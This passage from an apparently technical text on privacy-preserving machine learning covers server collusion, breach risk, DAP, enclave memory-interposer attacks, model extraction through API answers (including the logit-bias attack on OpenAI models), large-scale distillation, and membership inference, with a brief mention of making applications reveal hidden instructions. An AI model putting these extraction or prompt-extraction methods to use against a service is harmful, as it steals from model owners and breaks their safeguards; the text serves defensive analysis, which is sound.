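I think this argument is weaker than it looks. A share looks like a random number, so unless the hospital signed it, the recipient can show that it is genuine only by combining it with its own share, which means reading the data. Once the servers have exchanged shares, each has evidence that could ruin the other, which discourages both from confessing. The servers could also collude without exchanging shares, by running another secure computation on the stored shares, for example to train a second model for an insurer. They would see only the result, and neither would hold the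 other's shares as evidence.

Each of these reasons has some merit. For two large companies to collude, several people would have to take a serious legal risk for data that may be worth little to either company. But the reasons mostly concern deliberate collusion by management, and a single intruder, careless administrator or court might still be able to obtain both sets of shares.

### A server that opens its own account

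Keeping a server separate from the API users is much harder. Beskorovajnov, Eilebrecht and colleagues, in *A Formal Treatment of Homomorphic Encryption Based Outsourced Computation*, ran into this problem while designing a web service that matches people by their private profiles. Because such a service has to make joining easy, they consider it almost inevitable that a server administrator will create a client account and so know everything that client knows.

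In the single-server protocol for the diagnostic model, the clinic and the server can together read the company's weights. An administrator at the cloud provider could therefore defeat the protocol by registering one account as a clinic and sending in one made-up scan.

The company could accept only licensed clinics, but an intruder who stole one clinic's password would have the same access. A safer choice is a protocol such as SecureML's main version, in which extra accounts give a server only more answers.

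Two servers are easier to keep separate, because an administrator at Amazon cannot simply sign up to run Microsoft's servers. Beskorovajnov and colleagues therefore base their design on two dedicated servers that do not collude. They also wanted customers to be able to upload their data once and take no further part, which rules out designs that need customers' help to decrypt the result.

### Breaches with a common cause

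The earlier figure of 0.01% for a breach of both servers assumed that an intruder gets into each one independently, with a probability of 1%. Take these as yearly figures and add a common cause, such as a stolen password that opens both servers, with a probability of 0.5% a year. The probability that both fall becomes

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0051,

or about 0.51%, which is 51 times as high. A single server would now fall with a probability of about 1.5%, so adding the second one makes the records about three times as safe, not 100 times. Splitting the data among three servers, all of which an intruder would need, would only lower the risk from 0.51% to 0.50%.

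These probabilities are made up, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. When a common cause is much more likely than two independent breaches, it accounts for nearly all the risk, so removing it is better than adding servers.

Long storage adds to the risk, because shares stolen in different years can still be combined to recover the data. If the servers are compromised independently, each has a 9.6% chance of being compromised at least once in ten years, and there is a 0.91% chance that both are. The servers can counter this by refreshing the shares. In the earlier example, they held a patient's age, 71, as 340 and 731, with arithmetic that wraps around at 1,000. They agree on a random number, say 200. One server adds it and gets 540, and the other subtracts it and gets 531. The new shares still add up to 71, but an old 340 and a new 531 add up to 871, which doesn't reveal the age.

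If the servers refresh their shares every year and delete the old ones, an intruder has to breach both servers within the same year, and the ten-year risk from separate breaches drops to about 0.1%. Refreshing doesn't help against the common cause, which has a 4.9% chance of occurring over ten years.

### One developer with every password

*Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) describes how easily a common cause can compromise servers run by separate providers. A developer who backs up users' secret keys splits each key into shares, to avoid storing it in one place, and rents a virtual machine for each share from a different cloud provider. No cloud provider can read the keys on its own, but the developer's login details open every machine, so an attacker who steals those details can recover every user's key.

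The same would happen if the company behind the diagnostic model rented one server from Amazon and one from Microsoft and administered both. This arrangement would protect the hospitals' records from each cloud provider but not from the company, which is not supposed to see them.

The solution is to have different organisations control the servers, but this takes a lot of work. Dauterman and colleagues found that most of the systems they surveyed either needed difficult coordination between organisations or compromised on independence or functionality. Meta built a system that measures advertising jointly with each advertiser, and adding a new advertiser initially took months. Several companies that guard cryptocurrency keys split each key among hardware modules, but one company sets up and maintains all the modules, and its customers cannot check the setup.

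One of the best-documented deployments dates from the Covid-19 pandemic. Apple and Google's exposure notifications warned people who had been near an infected person, and health authorities wanted statistics from the phones without seeing any individual's data. Each phone split its data between two servers. The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit behind the free certificate service Let's Encrypt, ran one, and the US National Institutes of Health ran the other.

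Geoghegan (2022), in *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics*, writes that the team put the servers on two different clouds, Amazon's and Google's, so that nobody could reassemble the data. The two clouds then had to exchange files, and a program on Amazon's cloud needed four exchanges of credentials to download one file from Google's storage. Geoghegan warns that a mistake in configuring any of these exchanges could leave a security hole that undermines the cryptography. Testing was also difficult because a full test involved at least three organisations with no common release process or calendar.

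The phones also relied on an authority that Apple controlled to certify the servers' encryption keys. If it had certified false keys for both servers, whoever held those keys could have decrypted both shares. An honest-but-curious Apple would not do this, but an intruder in the certification system might. In the successor system, phones can fetch each server's keys directly from that server.

### The Distributed Aggregation Protocol

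That successor is the Distributed Aggregation Protocol, or DAP, which an internet standards group is developing. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) is its twentieth draft, published on October 21, 2026. Each client splits a measurement into two shares and includes a proof that the value lies in the permitted range. Two servers, the leader and the helper, check the proofs, and each adds up the shares it receives. A collector combines the two sums and learns only the total.

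The draft's privacy goal is stronger than security against one curious server. An attacker may control one of the two servers, the collector and some of the clients, which may include accounts the server opened itself. Even if the attacker departs from the protocol, it should learn nothing about the honest clients except the total of their measurements.

Fake clients can still make the total reveal one person's value. If the protocol releases a total only for batches of at least 100 reports, a curious leader could submit 99 reports with known values, wait for one patient's report, and subtract the 99 values from the total. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest checking clients' identities, routing reports through a proxy that hides where they come from, and adding noise for differential privacy. Their draft doesn't require client authentication, because many apps have no user accounts to check.

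If both servers disclose their unencrypted input shares, "purposefully or accidentally", individual reports are no longer private. A small disclosure could be enough. The client sends both encrypted shares to the leader, which passes one on to the helper. A leader that kept copies would need only the helper's private key, a few dozen bytes long, to read every report encrypted under it.

DAP's section on infrastructure diversity says that the two servers should not depend on any vendor that could reassemble the measurements. For example, if both stored their unencrypted shares in the same cloud storage service, the cloud vendor could add the shares up to recover the measurements. This is sound advice, but DAP has no way to enforce it. A client can refuse to take part if it distrusts the organisations that run the servers, but the protocol gives it no proof of where those organisations store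 their data.

DAP is in regular use. In *Divvi Up is providing privacy-preserving metrics for Firefox*, Pitman (2023) announced a deployment for Firefox through Divvi Up, ISRG's hosted service. Mozilla's *Firefox service providers and partners* lists Divvi Up as collecting telemetry for experiments through DAP. In *Production Multi-Party Computation via DAP*, Geoghegan and Jones (2026) reported in June that the system had run continuously for more than three years and processed 4.5 billion reports, with up to 450 million in a week.

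A helper that processes 100 million reports a week costs about $2,000 a month to run on Amazon's cloud. If the helper runs there, the organisation that runs the leader should keep its shares off Amazon's cloud to follow the draft's advice.

ISRG's service makes it much easier to find a second operator, but many applications may then choose ISRG. An intruder there would obtain one of the two shares of each application's data, and could then target the partner with the weakest security to get the matching share. Operators can also have financial ties. ISRG's *Divvi Up Receives Funding from Internet Society Foundation and Meta* names Meta as one of the project's funders. This doesn't give Meta access to any shares, but if Meta used the service for its own data, ISRG would depend partly on money from the other operator.

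Other systems have ended. US states had switched off most of their exposure notification apps by mid-2023, so little was left for the pandemic statistics to cover. Google's *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* announced the removal of Chrome's Private Aggregation API, which was used in about 3% of page loads. The API's server-side summaries were due to stop by late December 2025.

### Shared clouds, shared software and courts

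Designers may be tempted to put both servers in the same place for speed. A hospital that copied SecureML's test setup, with both servers in one Amazon region, would give Amazon both shares of every record. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that two parties in the same cloud data centre do not provide distributed trust, because one malicious employee could read the memory of both machines. Customers who trust the cloud provider that much could let it compute on the combined data directly, without cryptography.

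Earlier studies found that a local network could make these protocols up to ten times faster than a long-distance connection, which makes it very tempting to put the parties in one trust domain. Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues made the protocols up to ten times faster again by redesigning the software for a fast local network. To keep the speed without sharing a trust domain, they propose that competing cloud companies build small data centres in the same city block, each with its own staff, and connect them by cable. A suitable 150-metre cable costs about $500. In 2025 they knew of no such deployment.

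Otherwise unrelated organisations often run the same software. In December 2021, the Log4Shell flaw in a widely used logging library let attackers run their own code on vulnerable servers at many unrelated companies. Two non-colluding servers that used this library would both have been vulnerable at the same time. An open standard such as DAP helps because the leader and the helper can run programs from different developers. They lose that advantage if both install the same free program from ISRG.

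A court can obtain data from organisations that would never choose to collude. In May 2025, in the *New York Times* copyright case, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. That order concerned one company's own records, but a court with authority over both server operators could order each to keep its shares past their scheduled deletion and later hand them over.

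The most reliable defence is not to have the data. Browsers used to ask Let's Encrypt whether a website's certificate was still valid, and these requests revealed which sites people visited. ISRG (2025) explained that it had always dropped this data immediately, but that even a well-intentioned certificate authority could make a mistake or "be compelled to save that data", so it shut the service down. The hospitals' servers have to receive shares, but they can delete them after training. They can also operate in different countries, although this makes the connection between them slower.

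### How large a penalty would have to be

If non-collusion depends on incentives, it should be possible to calculate how strong they need to be. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (Lin, Yu et al., 2026) does this for groups that jointly hold a decryption key. Its main example is a blockchain committee that could sell early access to other people's trades, but it also applies the model to federated learning under a shared key.

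Suppose a coalition sells its key in round *t*. The buyer can then read that round and perhaps later ones. If round *r* is worth *v*ᵣ to the coalition, the sale brings in

Λₜ = Σ δ^(*r*−*t*) · *v*ᵣ,

where the sum runs over all rounds that the buyer can read, and δ, which is at most 1, reduces the value of later gains. Honest behaviour is the better choice if the penalty is at least as large as the highest Λₜ for any round in which the coalition could sell.

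Suppose training runs for *T* rounds, each worth 1 unit, with no discount for later gains. If one key protects every round, a sale in the first round exposes them all, so the penalty has to be *T*. If each round has its own key, a sale brings in only 1 unit and a penalty of 1 is enough. Over 50 rounds, changing keys therefore reduces the required penalty from 50 units to 1. If the coalition is caught only with probability *p*, the penalty has to rise by a factor of 1/*p*. With a 20% chance of detection, it would be 250 units for a single key and 5 for changing keys.

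Lin and colleagues also work through an example in money, with each round worth at most $50,000 and δ = 0.95.

| How long a stolen key works | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| One round | $50,000 |
| Four rounds | $185,494 |
| Forever | $1,000,000 |

A $500,000 fine with a 40% chance of detection is an expected penalty of $200,000. That is enough to deter collusion if the key works for up to four rounds, but only a fifth of what is needed if the key is permanent.

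In the model, every leak becomes public and the guilty parties then lose their role. This assumption may be reasonable on a blockchain, where anyone can look for suspicious trades. It fits patient records poorly, because an insurer that bought them could use them quietly for years. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that unidentified leakers would receive the next key. A coalition that could keep leaking after a single penalty would profit from every later round, so the penalty would again have to be *T*, even with a new key for each round.

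The model counts only the current and future rounds because it assumes that older data has already become public, which is never true of patient records. A stolen long-lived key would also open any ciphertexts kept from earlier rounds, so Lin and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound for medical data.

There is little evidence on how often secret collusion is detected. *TEEBFT* (Shamis, Stephenson and Zhou, 2025) uses an estimate from a 1991 study of price-fixing, which put a cartel's risk of getting caught at 13–17% a year. At 15%, a fine would have to be nearly seven times the gain to deter collusion. But cartels raise prices, which customers notice, whereas a hospital would see no change if two servers pooled their shares. If the chance of detection were 1%, it would take a $1 billion fine to deter a coalition that stood to gain $10 million. European data protection law allows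 fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or $400 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion.

Shamis and colleagues reach a far more optimistic conclusion for five cloud providers, any three of which could break the system together. With *K* colluders, a loss of *F* for each if they get caught, and a fraction β of the protected value that they could actually extract, the system can safely protect

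*V* = *K* · *F* · *p* / (β · (1 − *p*)).

They set *K* to 3, *F* to $135 billion, *p* to 15% and β to 6%, and get about $1.2 trillion. The $135 billion loss assumes that a company worth $1.8 trillion loses 7.5% of its market value. If the chance of detection is 1% instead of 15%, the same formula gives about $68 billion. The calculation also treats each provider as a single rational decision-maker, so it doesn't cover a bribed technician, who wouldn't bear the $135 billion loss.

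### The chip maker as the second trust domain

An enclave can replace the second organisation, but this still depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding. The provider has the machine but should not be able to extract the keys inside the processor. The chip maker certifies those keys but never receives the clinic's scan. To read the scan without breaking the hardware, the two would have to work together. For example, the chip maker could certify a false key, which the provider could use to pass off an ordinary program as an enclave.

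Dauterman and colleagues use this idea to let a single developer build a system with several trust domains. The developer runs one server without an enclave and places the others in enclaves on different clouds, preferably with chips from different makers. Before sending data, a user's device uses attestation to check that all the enclaves run the same program and that this program matches the published source code. The enclaves also keep an unalterable log of all earlier programs.

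The developer no longer has to persuade another organisation to run a server, but users rely on somebody reading the source code, and they can detect a bad program but not prevent it. A developer who can push updates could hide a backdoor that reviewers miss. Only a few manufacturers make chips with enclaves, so a system with many servers has to use the same manufacturer's chips in more than one of them. Ming and colleagues give the messaging service Signal as a practical example of this approach. Its system for recovering users' data uses enclaves from different platforms so that it does not depend on a single manufacturer.

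### Private AI services

The large private AI services mostly run the whole model on protected hardware under one operator, without splitting the user's data between organisations. For its original Private Cloud Compute, Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers, so the chip maker is not a separate trust domain. To compensate, Apple publishes its server software for outside researchers to inspect, and a user's device sends requests only to servers whose software appears in a public log. An outside company relays the requests so that Apple does not see the user's network address.

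Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025, which runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips. The security firm NCC Group reviewed it and concluded that the design strongly limits the exposure of user data, unless Google as an organisation decides otherwise. The design protects users well against a curious employee or an intruder with access to part of the system, but not against Google itself. A court order addressed to the company could have the same effect as a decision by its management.

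Apple's newer service on Google's cloud divides the roles among more companies. Apple supplies the software, Google has the machines, and Intel and NVIDIA make the processors. Meta's Private Processing, which offers AI features in WhatsApp, uses AMD and NVIDIA processors on machines that Meta operates. In both services, the chip makers are separate trust domains as long as someone with physical access to a machine cannot bypass the chip's protection.

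### Physical access to the memory

In 2025, three attacks showed that this condition often fails. An enclave's data leaves the processor whenever the program stores it in the machine's memory modules. The processor encrypts the data first, but in current server chips the encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module.

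| Attack | Memory type | Equipment cost | Protection attacked | What the attackers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Access to SGX enclave memory, false attestation on AMD |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX | The key that signs attestations |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Attestation keys on Intel, other signing keys on AMD |

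TDX and SEV-SNP protect entire virtual machines, while SGX protects smaller enclaves. In Battering RAM, by De Meulemeester and colleagues, the interposer behaves normally while the machine starts up and checks its memory. It later redirects some addresses, which lets the attacker capture encrypted data and replay it elsewhere. In WireTap and TEE.fail, the interposer only records memory traffic. The attacker uses control of the operating system to make the enclave write to chosen addresses, records the ciphertexts, and compares them with ciphertexts of known values. An attacker who does this while the enclave computes a signature can work out the secret signing key.

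A stolen attestation key does more damage than a single stolen scan. With the key, the cloud provider can run an ordinary program, sign a statement that the program is in a genuine enclave, and receive the clinic's scans in readable form. The clinic's check succeeds because the signature is valid. TEE.fail also showed that forged Intel attestations could make a customer believe that an AI workload had NVIDIA's protection when it did not.

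The provider does not need the chip maker's help for any of this, so the clinic no longer has a second trust domain. Extracting the key and forging attestations go beyond honest-but-curious behaviour, but a technician with cheap equipment and an hour alone at one machine might manage the physical part. Intel and AMD both exclude physical attacks of this kind from the protection they promise. The clinic then has to rely on locked doors, cameras and staff checks at the data centre, all of which the provider controls.

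The three teams attacked chips in their own laboratories, not the services of Apple, Google or Meta. Their interposers fit between a processor and a removable memory module, so the attacks don't carry over directly to every chip design. But Apple's service on Google's cloud uses Intel processors, and the attacks show that users of such services have to trust whoever can open the machine.

Attestation normally proves that a chip is genuine, but not where it is. An attacker can therefore extract a key from a machine bought for the purpose and use the key elsewhere. Shamis and colleagues point to work on "proof of cloud", which aims to establish where an enclave is running. This would exclude machines in an attacker's basement, but it wouldn't stop a cloud provider from attacking machines in its own data centre. Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues suggest tamper-proof cages that erase the memory or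 cut the power when opened, but they leave the design to future work.

A more practical option is to combine secret sharing with enclaves, as in *CoVault* (2022), an analytics platform for personal data. If the hospitals split their records between enclaves at two cloud providers, with chips from different makers, a technician with an interposer at one provider obtains only random-looking shares. To read the records, an attacker would have to break or bypass the protection at both providers.

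## What an API user learns from the answers

A secure protocol can hide everything from the clinic except the answers the clinic pays for. Those answers have to be correct, so an attack that uses only the answers works as well against a perfectly secure protocol as against an ordinary API.

An honest-but-curious clinic can also choose revealing questions without breaking the protocol, because the simulation definition covers every possible input. It can make up a scan to probe the model, encrypt it correctly, send every message as agreed and study the answer. Cai and colleagues consider a client who crafts inputs to learn about the model, and they add randomness to one internal step of SecDTD to prevent this. They can't do the same for the final answer, because the client is entitled to it. The company could forbid probing in its contract, but the security proof doesn't depend on whether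 the clinic complies.

### Solving for the weights of a linear model

Model extraction means recovering a model's weights, or a working copy of it, from its answers. It is easiest for a linear model, which multiplies each of *d* features by a weight and adds a constant called the bias:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*_d*x*_d + *b*.

The user knows the features and sees the score, so each query gives one linear equation in the *d* + 1 unknowns. Finding them all takes *d* + 1 suitable queries.

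Suppose the company sells a simple model that rates a lung nodule by its diameter in millimetres and the patient's age. Its secret weights are 0.2 and 0.05, and its bias is −4. The clinic makes up three patients:

| Diameter | Age | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 60 | 1.0 |

The first two patients differ only in diameter, by 10 mm, and their scores differ by 2, so the first weight is 0.2. Ten more years of age add 0.5, so the second weight is 0.05. The bias is then 0.5 − 2 − 2.5 = −4, and the clinic now knows all the model's parameters.

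The queries are suitable if no patient's score can be worked out from the others. Patients with the values (10, 50), (20, 60) and (30, 70) would not be suitable, because they lie on a straight line and the first two scores determine the third. The clinic can use plausible patients, like the three in the table, and 31 suitable ones would be enough to recover a model with 30 features.

Many services return a probability *p* instead of a raw score. If the model uses the standard logistic function, the clinic can compute ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) to recover the score and proceed as before.

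Neural networks are harder to extract because their output is not a linear function of the input. But a network that uses only ReLU between its linear layers is piecewise linear, and researchers have extracted small networks of this kind by changing the input slightly and observing the output. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why these attacks don't scale to commercial language models. For example, such models are far larger, use activation functions other than ReLU, and take words as input, which a user can't change by a tiny amount. A diagnostic model takes pixel values, so it lacks this last protection, but it would still be much larger than the networks researchers have fully extracted.

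### The last layer of a language model

Carlini and colleagues found a way to extract the last layer of a large language model exactly. Before the model picks the next token, it computes a hidden state of *h* numbers, where *h* is the hidden width. The last layer multiplies this state by a matrix **W** to produce one score for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. In one version of LLaMA, for example, *h* is 4,096 and *l* is 32,000.

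The scores therefore can't vary freely. For example, a toy model might have a hidden state of two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens, whose scores are the first number, the second number and their sum. One prompt might give the scores (2, 1, 3) and another (1, 4, 5). A third might give (3, 5, 8), which is the first two lists added together. Every list of scores this model can produce is a weighted sum of the first two.

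In a real model, every list of scores is likewise a combination of *h* basic lists. A user can send random prompts, collect the scores and count how many lists are independent of one another. When Carlini and colleagues did this with Pythia-1.4B, an open model of width 2,048, the count stopped growing at 2,048 no matter how many more prompts they sent. Because of rounding errors, no list is an exact combination of the others, so in practice the user looks for the point where the remaining variation drops sharply.

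The same lists reveal **W** itself, up to multiplication by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix. The model's owner could multiply every hidden state by such a matrix and compensate in the last layer without changing any answer, so a user can't tell from the answers alone which version is in use.

Commercial services didn't return complete lists of scores. OpenAI's API returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the top five tokens, and it let users add a bias to the score of any token they chose. Together, these features let a user work out how far any token's score was below the top one. Suppose the most likely token has a score of 8 and a token far down the list has a score of 3. The user adds a bias of 20 to the second token, which raises its score to 23 and puts it in the top five. The two log-probabilities then differ by 15. The user subtracts this from the bias and learns that the token's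 original score is 5 below the top one. Each query reveals four such differences.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five models that were available on January 1, 2024.

| Model | Hidden width | API fees to find the width | API fees to recover the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
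| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The attack needs many small queries (up to 4 million to find the width of babbage), but each one costs almost nothing.

The last layer holds only a small part of a model's weights, about 131 million of seven billion (2%) in one LLaMA model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the earlier layers. After learning of the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive, so these prices no longer apply.

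Users can still learn some facts about a model from the text it produces alone. The tool LLMmap sends an application eight well-chosen questions and identifies which of 42 model versions is behind it with more than 95% accuracy. Other simple questions make applications reveal the hidden instructions their developers wrote.

### Copying through millions of answers

A competitor doesn't need the original weights if it can train its own model to give similar answers. Training a model this way is called distillation, and AI companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. By 2026, distillation without the owner's permission had become a much larger concern than equation solving.

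In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Between May and July, Anthropic counted a further 151 million exchanges that it attributed to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions only one misuse case involving the company's strongest class of models, a distillation case.

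In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a broader accusation in a joint advisory on large-scale distillation by Chinese companies. They named the same four companies plus StepFun and Z.AI, and described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. The companies allegedly reached the American models through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies, and switched automatically to another route when one was blocked. They were especially interested in the reasoning that models write out before answering.

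Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the advisory contains at least one mistake. It dates DeepSeek's collection of training data for two models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of sources includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. The general pattern is still credible, given the number of accounts and exchanges Anthropic reports.

It is less clear how much the copiers gained. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier finding that imitation mostly transfers a model's style, and rarely its knowledge or abilities, but the US agencies say distillation significantly shortened development times. The earlier imitators may have had too little data or the wrong kind, since a model learns more from a written-out chain of reasoning than from a finished answer.

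All of this violated Anthropic's terms of service, but in cryptographic terms these users were honest-but-curious, because they sent well-formed requests and used the answers. A protocol that hid every query from Anthropic and every weight from the users would have given them the same training data.

### Membership inference as a game

An API user can also use the answers to infer whether a given patient's record was in the model's training data, which is called membership inference. If one of the hospitals treats only cancer, a user who learns that it contributed someone's scan can conclude that the person was probably a cancer patient.

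Researchers define the attack as a game:

1. A referee trains a model on a set of records.
2. The referee flips a coin. On heads, the referee picks a record from the training set, called a member. On tails, the referee picks one from the same source that was not in the set.
3. The attacker receives the record, queries the model and computes a score. If the score is above a threshold, the attacker guesses "member".

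The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attacker identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker mistakes for members. A lower threshold raises both. To compare attacks without fixing a threshold, researchers often use the AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack has an AUC of 1.

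The AUC can be misleading, because an attack may rank members slightly higher than non-members on average without identifying any member with confidence. The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 1%, is a better measure of privacy risk. An attacker who identifies 5% of patients and is almost never wrong about them does more harm than one who guesses everyone's membership with 55% accuracy.

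Most attacks on language models use the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of a text, since training on the text raises them. Common phrases have high probabilities even if the model did not train on the text, so stronger attacks compare the model's probabilities with those of reference models, which are similar but did not train on the text.

### How well the attacks work on language models

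In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested an attacker with very large resources. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights on web text. They trained each reference model on a random half of a pool of texts, so every text was in the training data of some models but not others. For each text, the attacker could learn how models behave with and without it in their training data, then check which behavior the target model matched better.

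With 128 reference models, the attack clearly beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when each model was trained for a single pass over the standard amount of data for its size. The highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million weights. The largest model, with about a billion weights, gave 0.553. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

Many earlier studies had reported better results with much simpler attacks. These studies usually took members from before the model's training cutoff and non-members from after it. Such texts differ in topic and vocabulary, and on several of these tests, a classifier that doesn't use the model at all does better than the published attacks. To remove these differences, *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched members and non-members from nine kinds of training data on vocabulary and, where possible,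 on date and quality. A classifier given only the words then had an AUC of 0.50, which is chance.

Of 18 attacks that try to tell whether a text was in a model's training data, the best two each averaged an AUC of 0.68 on models with 1 to 32 billion weights. One of these is among the simplest, and compares how poorly the model predicts a text with how well an ordinary compression program can shrink it. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other data. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the training and non-training texts, the AUCs of the attacks that need no labelled examples shifted by up to 0.42, so a high AUC on a badly matched test is very weak evidence that an attack works.

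The most careful measurement so far is in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, by Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026). The Allen Institute for AI had published OLMo 2 1B, a language model with a billion weights, along with its data and training recipe. Banaei and colleagues repeated a late, 50-billion-token stage of its training. The only change was to insert one document from each of 7,814 pairs into the data. They matched the documents in each pair by source, length and difficulty, and chose at random which one to insert. The institute's own model was trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions, so it served as an ideal reference model that no real attacker would have.

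The main results concern 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, each of which it saw at most once. Training on a document made each of its tokens about 2% more likely on average. In 85% of pairs, the inserted document's probability rose more than its partner's. But the effect varies so much between documents that it rarely reveals whether a particular one was used in training. With the ideal reference, the AUC was 0.767, and at a false-positive rate of 1% the attack found only 3.8% of members.

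If 200 of 100,000 documents were in the training data, the attack would find about 8 of the 200 and wrongly flag 998 of the other documents. Two refinements helped somewhat. One raised the AUC to 0.816, and the other raised the share of training documents found to 8.8%.

| Study | Weights in the target model | Reference models | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and colleagues | 10 million to 1 billion | 128 | 0.699 (highest with standard training) |
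| Shi and colleagues | 1 to 32 billion | None | 0.68 (average of the best attack) |
| Banaei and colleagues | 1 billion | None | 0.566 (best attack) |
| Banaei and colleagues | 1 billion | Same recipe and data, other order | 0.745 |
| Banaei and colleagues | 1 billion | Ideal | 0.767 (0.816 when refined) |

The two results without reference models differ partly because Banaei and colleagues also matched their documents by difficulty. Simple attacks mostly measure how predictable a text is, so they lose most of their advantage when members and non-members are equally predictable.

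Some documents are much easier to identify than others. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each source, the attack with the ideal reference found 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Repetition had an even larger effect. The attack found 6% of papers that the model was trained on once, 14% of those it was trained on twice, 41% after four times and 79% after eight. These figures are rough because each is based on about 100 pairs.

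It is also much easier to show that a whole collection was in the training data than to show that a single document was. With the ideal reference, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detection, and with a retrained model, 14 were enough. The attacker must have comparable documents that were certainly not in the data, because training on the inserted papers also made other scientific papers about 4% more likely, more than the 2% that a paper gained from its own inclusion. Without those documents, an attacker could easily mistake a model trained on similar papers for one trained on these.

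An API user who correctly determines whether a text was in the training data may still not know whether its content was. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with texts inside it, and that a paraphrased training text can still contain the sensitive facts. Zhou and colleagues list no membership inference study that tested a commercial service.

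These weak results offer the three hospitals little reassurance, because a diagnostic model is usually trained many times over on a much smaller set of scans, while large language models are trained on most texts only once or a few times among billions of others. Hayes and colleagues found that training twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the attack's AUC against one model from 0.620 to 0.744. Zhou and colleagues likewise consider small, repetitive fine-tuning data sets more exposed than the data used for initial training.

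A low score for membership inference doesn't rule out worse leaks. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily an attacker could extract a text and how well membership inference worked on it. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack that made ChatGPT repeat training data verbatim at about 150 times the normal rate.

### Rounding and withholding scores

A company can limit extraction by giving less detailed answers, but rounding has to be very coarse to matter. Suppose the nodule model returns probabilities, and the clinic sends the same three made-up patients as before and solves for the weights:

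| Probability returned | Weight for diameter | Weight for age | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.200 | 0.050 | −4.00 |
| To the nearest 1% | 0.195 | 0.051 | −3.99 |
| To the nearest 10% | 0.179 | 0.044 | −3.60 |

More queries would reduce the remaining errors.

The company could withhold the probability and return only "suspicious" or "harmless", depending on whether the score is above zero. The clinic can still search for the nodule size at which the answer changes, which is 7.5 mm for a patient aged 50 and 5 mm for one aged 60. Each query halves the range, so ten queries narrow it from 20 mm to 0.02 mm. The straight line through the two points separates suspicious nodules from harmless ones, so after about 20 queries the clinic can reproduce every answer the service gives, though not the scores behind them.

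Language model providers face a similar problem. Even if the API hides all probabilities, a user who can add a bias to a token's score can estimate that score by raising the bias until the model chooses the token. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, the best attack of this kind needed 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 when the API also returned probabilities. They suggest preventing both versions by replacing the adjustable bias with a list of tokens that the model must not use. Hiding probabilities is more effective against the membership attacks described above, which need the probability of every token in the text.

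With encrypted prediction, the parties have to shorten the answer before anyone decrypts it. In the homomorphic protocol for the clinic's scan, the clinic decrypts a score for every possible diagnosis. To return only the most likely diagnosis, the provider would have to find the largest score while the scores are still encrypted, which takes far more computation than returning them all.

Adding random noise to each answer helps only for a while, because the noise averages out over many answers, as it does over repeated decryptions. Suppose the noise on the nodule score has a standard deviation of 0.5. An estimate of the diameter's weight from two patients whose nodules differ by 10 mm in diameter would typically be off by 0.07, about a third of the true value. Averaging over 100 such pairs would reduce the typical error to 0.007.

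### Limits on the number of queries

A limit on queries works best when the model is large. Three queries are enough to extract the nodule model, and any limit practical for a clinic would allow that many. But a network with 25 million weights that returns ten scores per scan gives at most ten equations per scan, so solving for every weight would take roughly 2.5 million scans. Building a working copy could take far fewer, because the copy doesn't have to match every weight.

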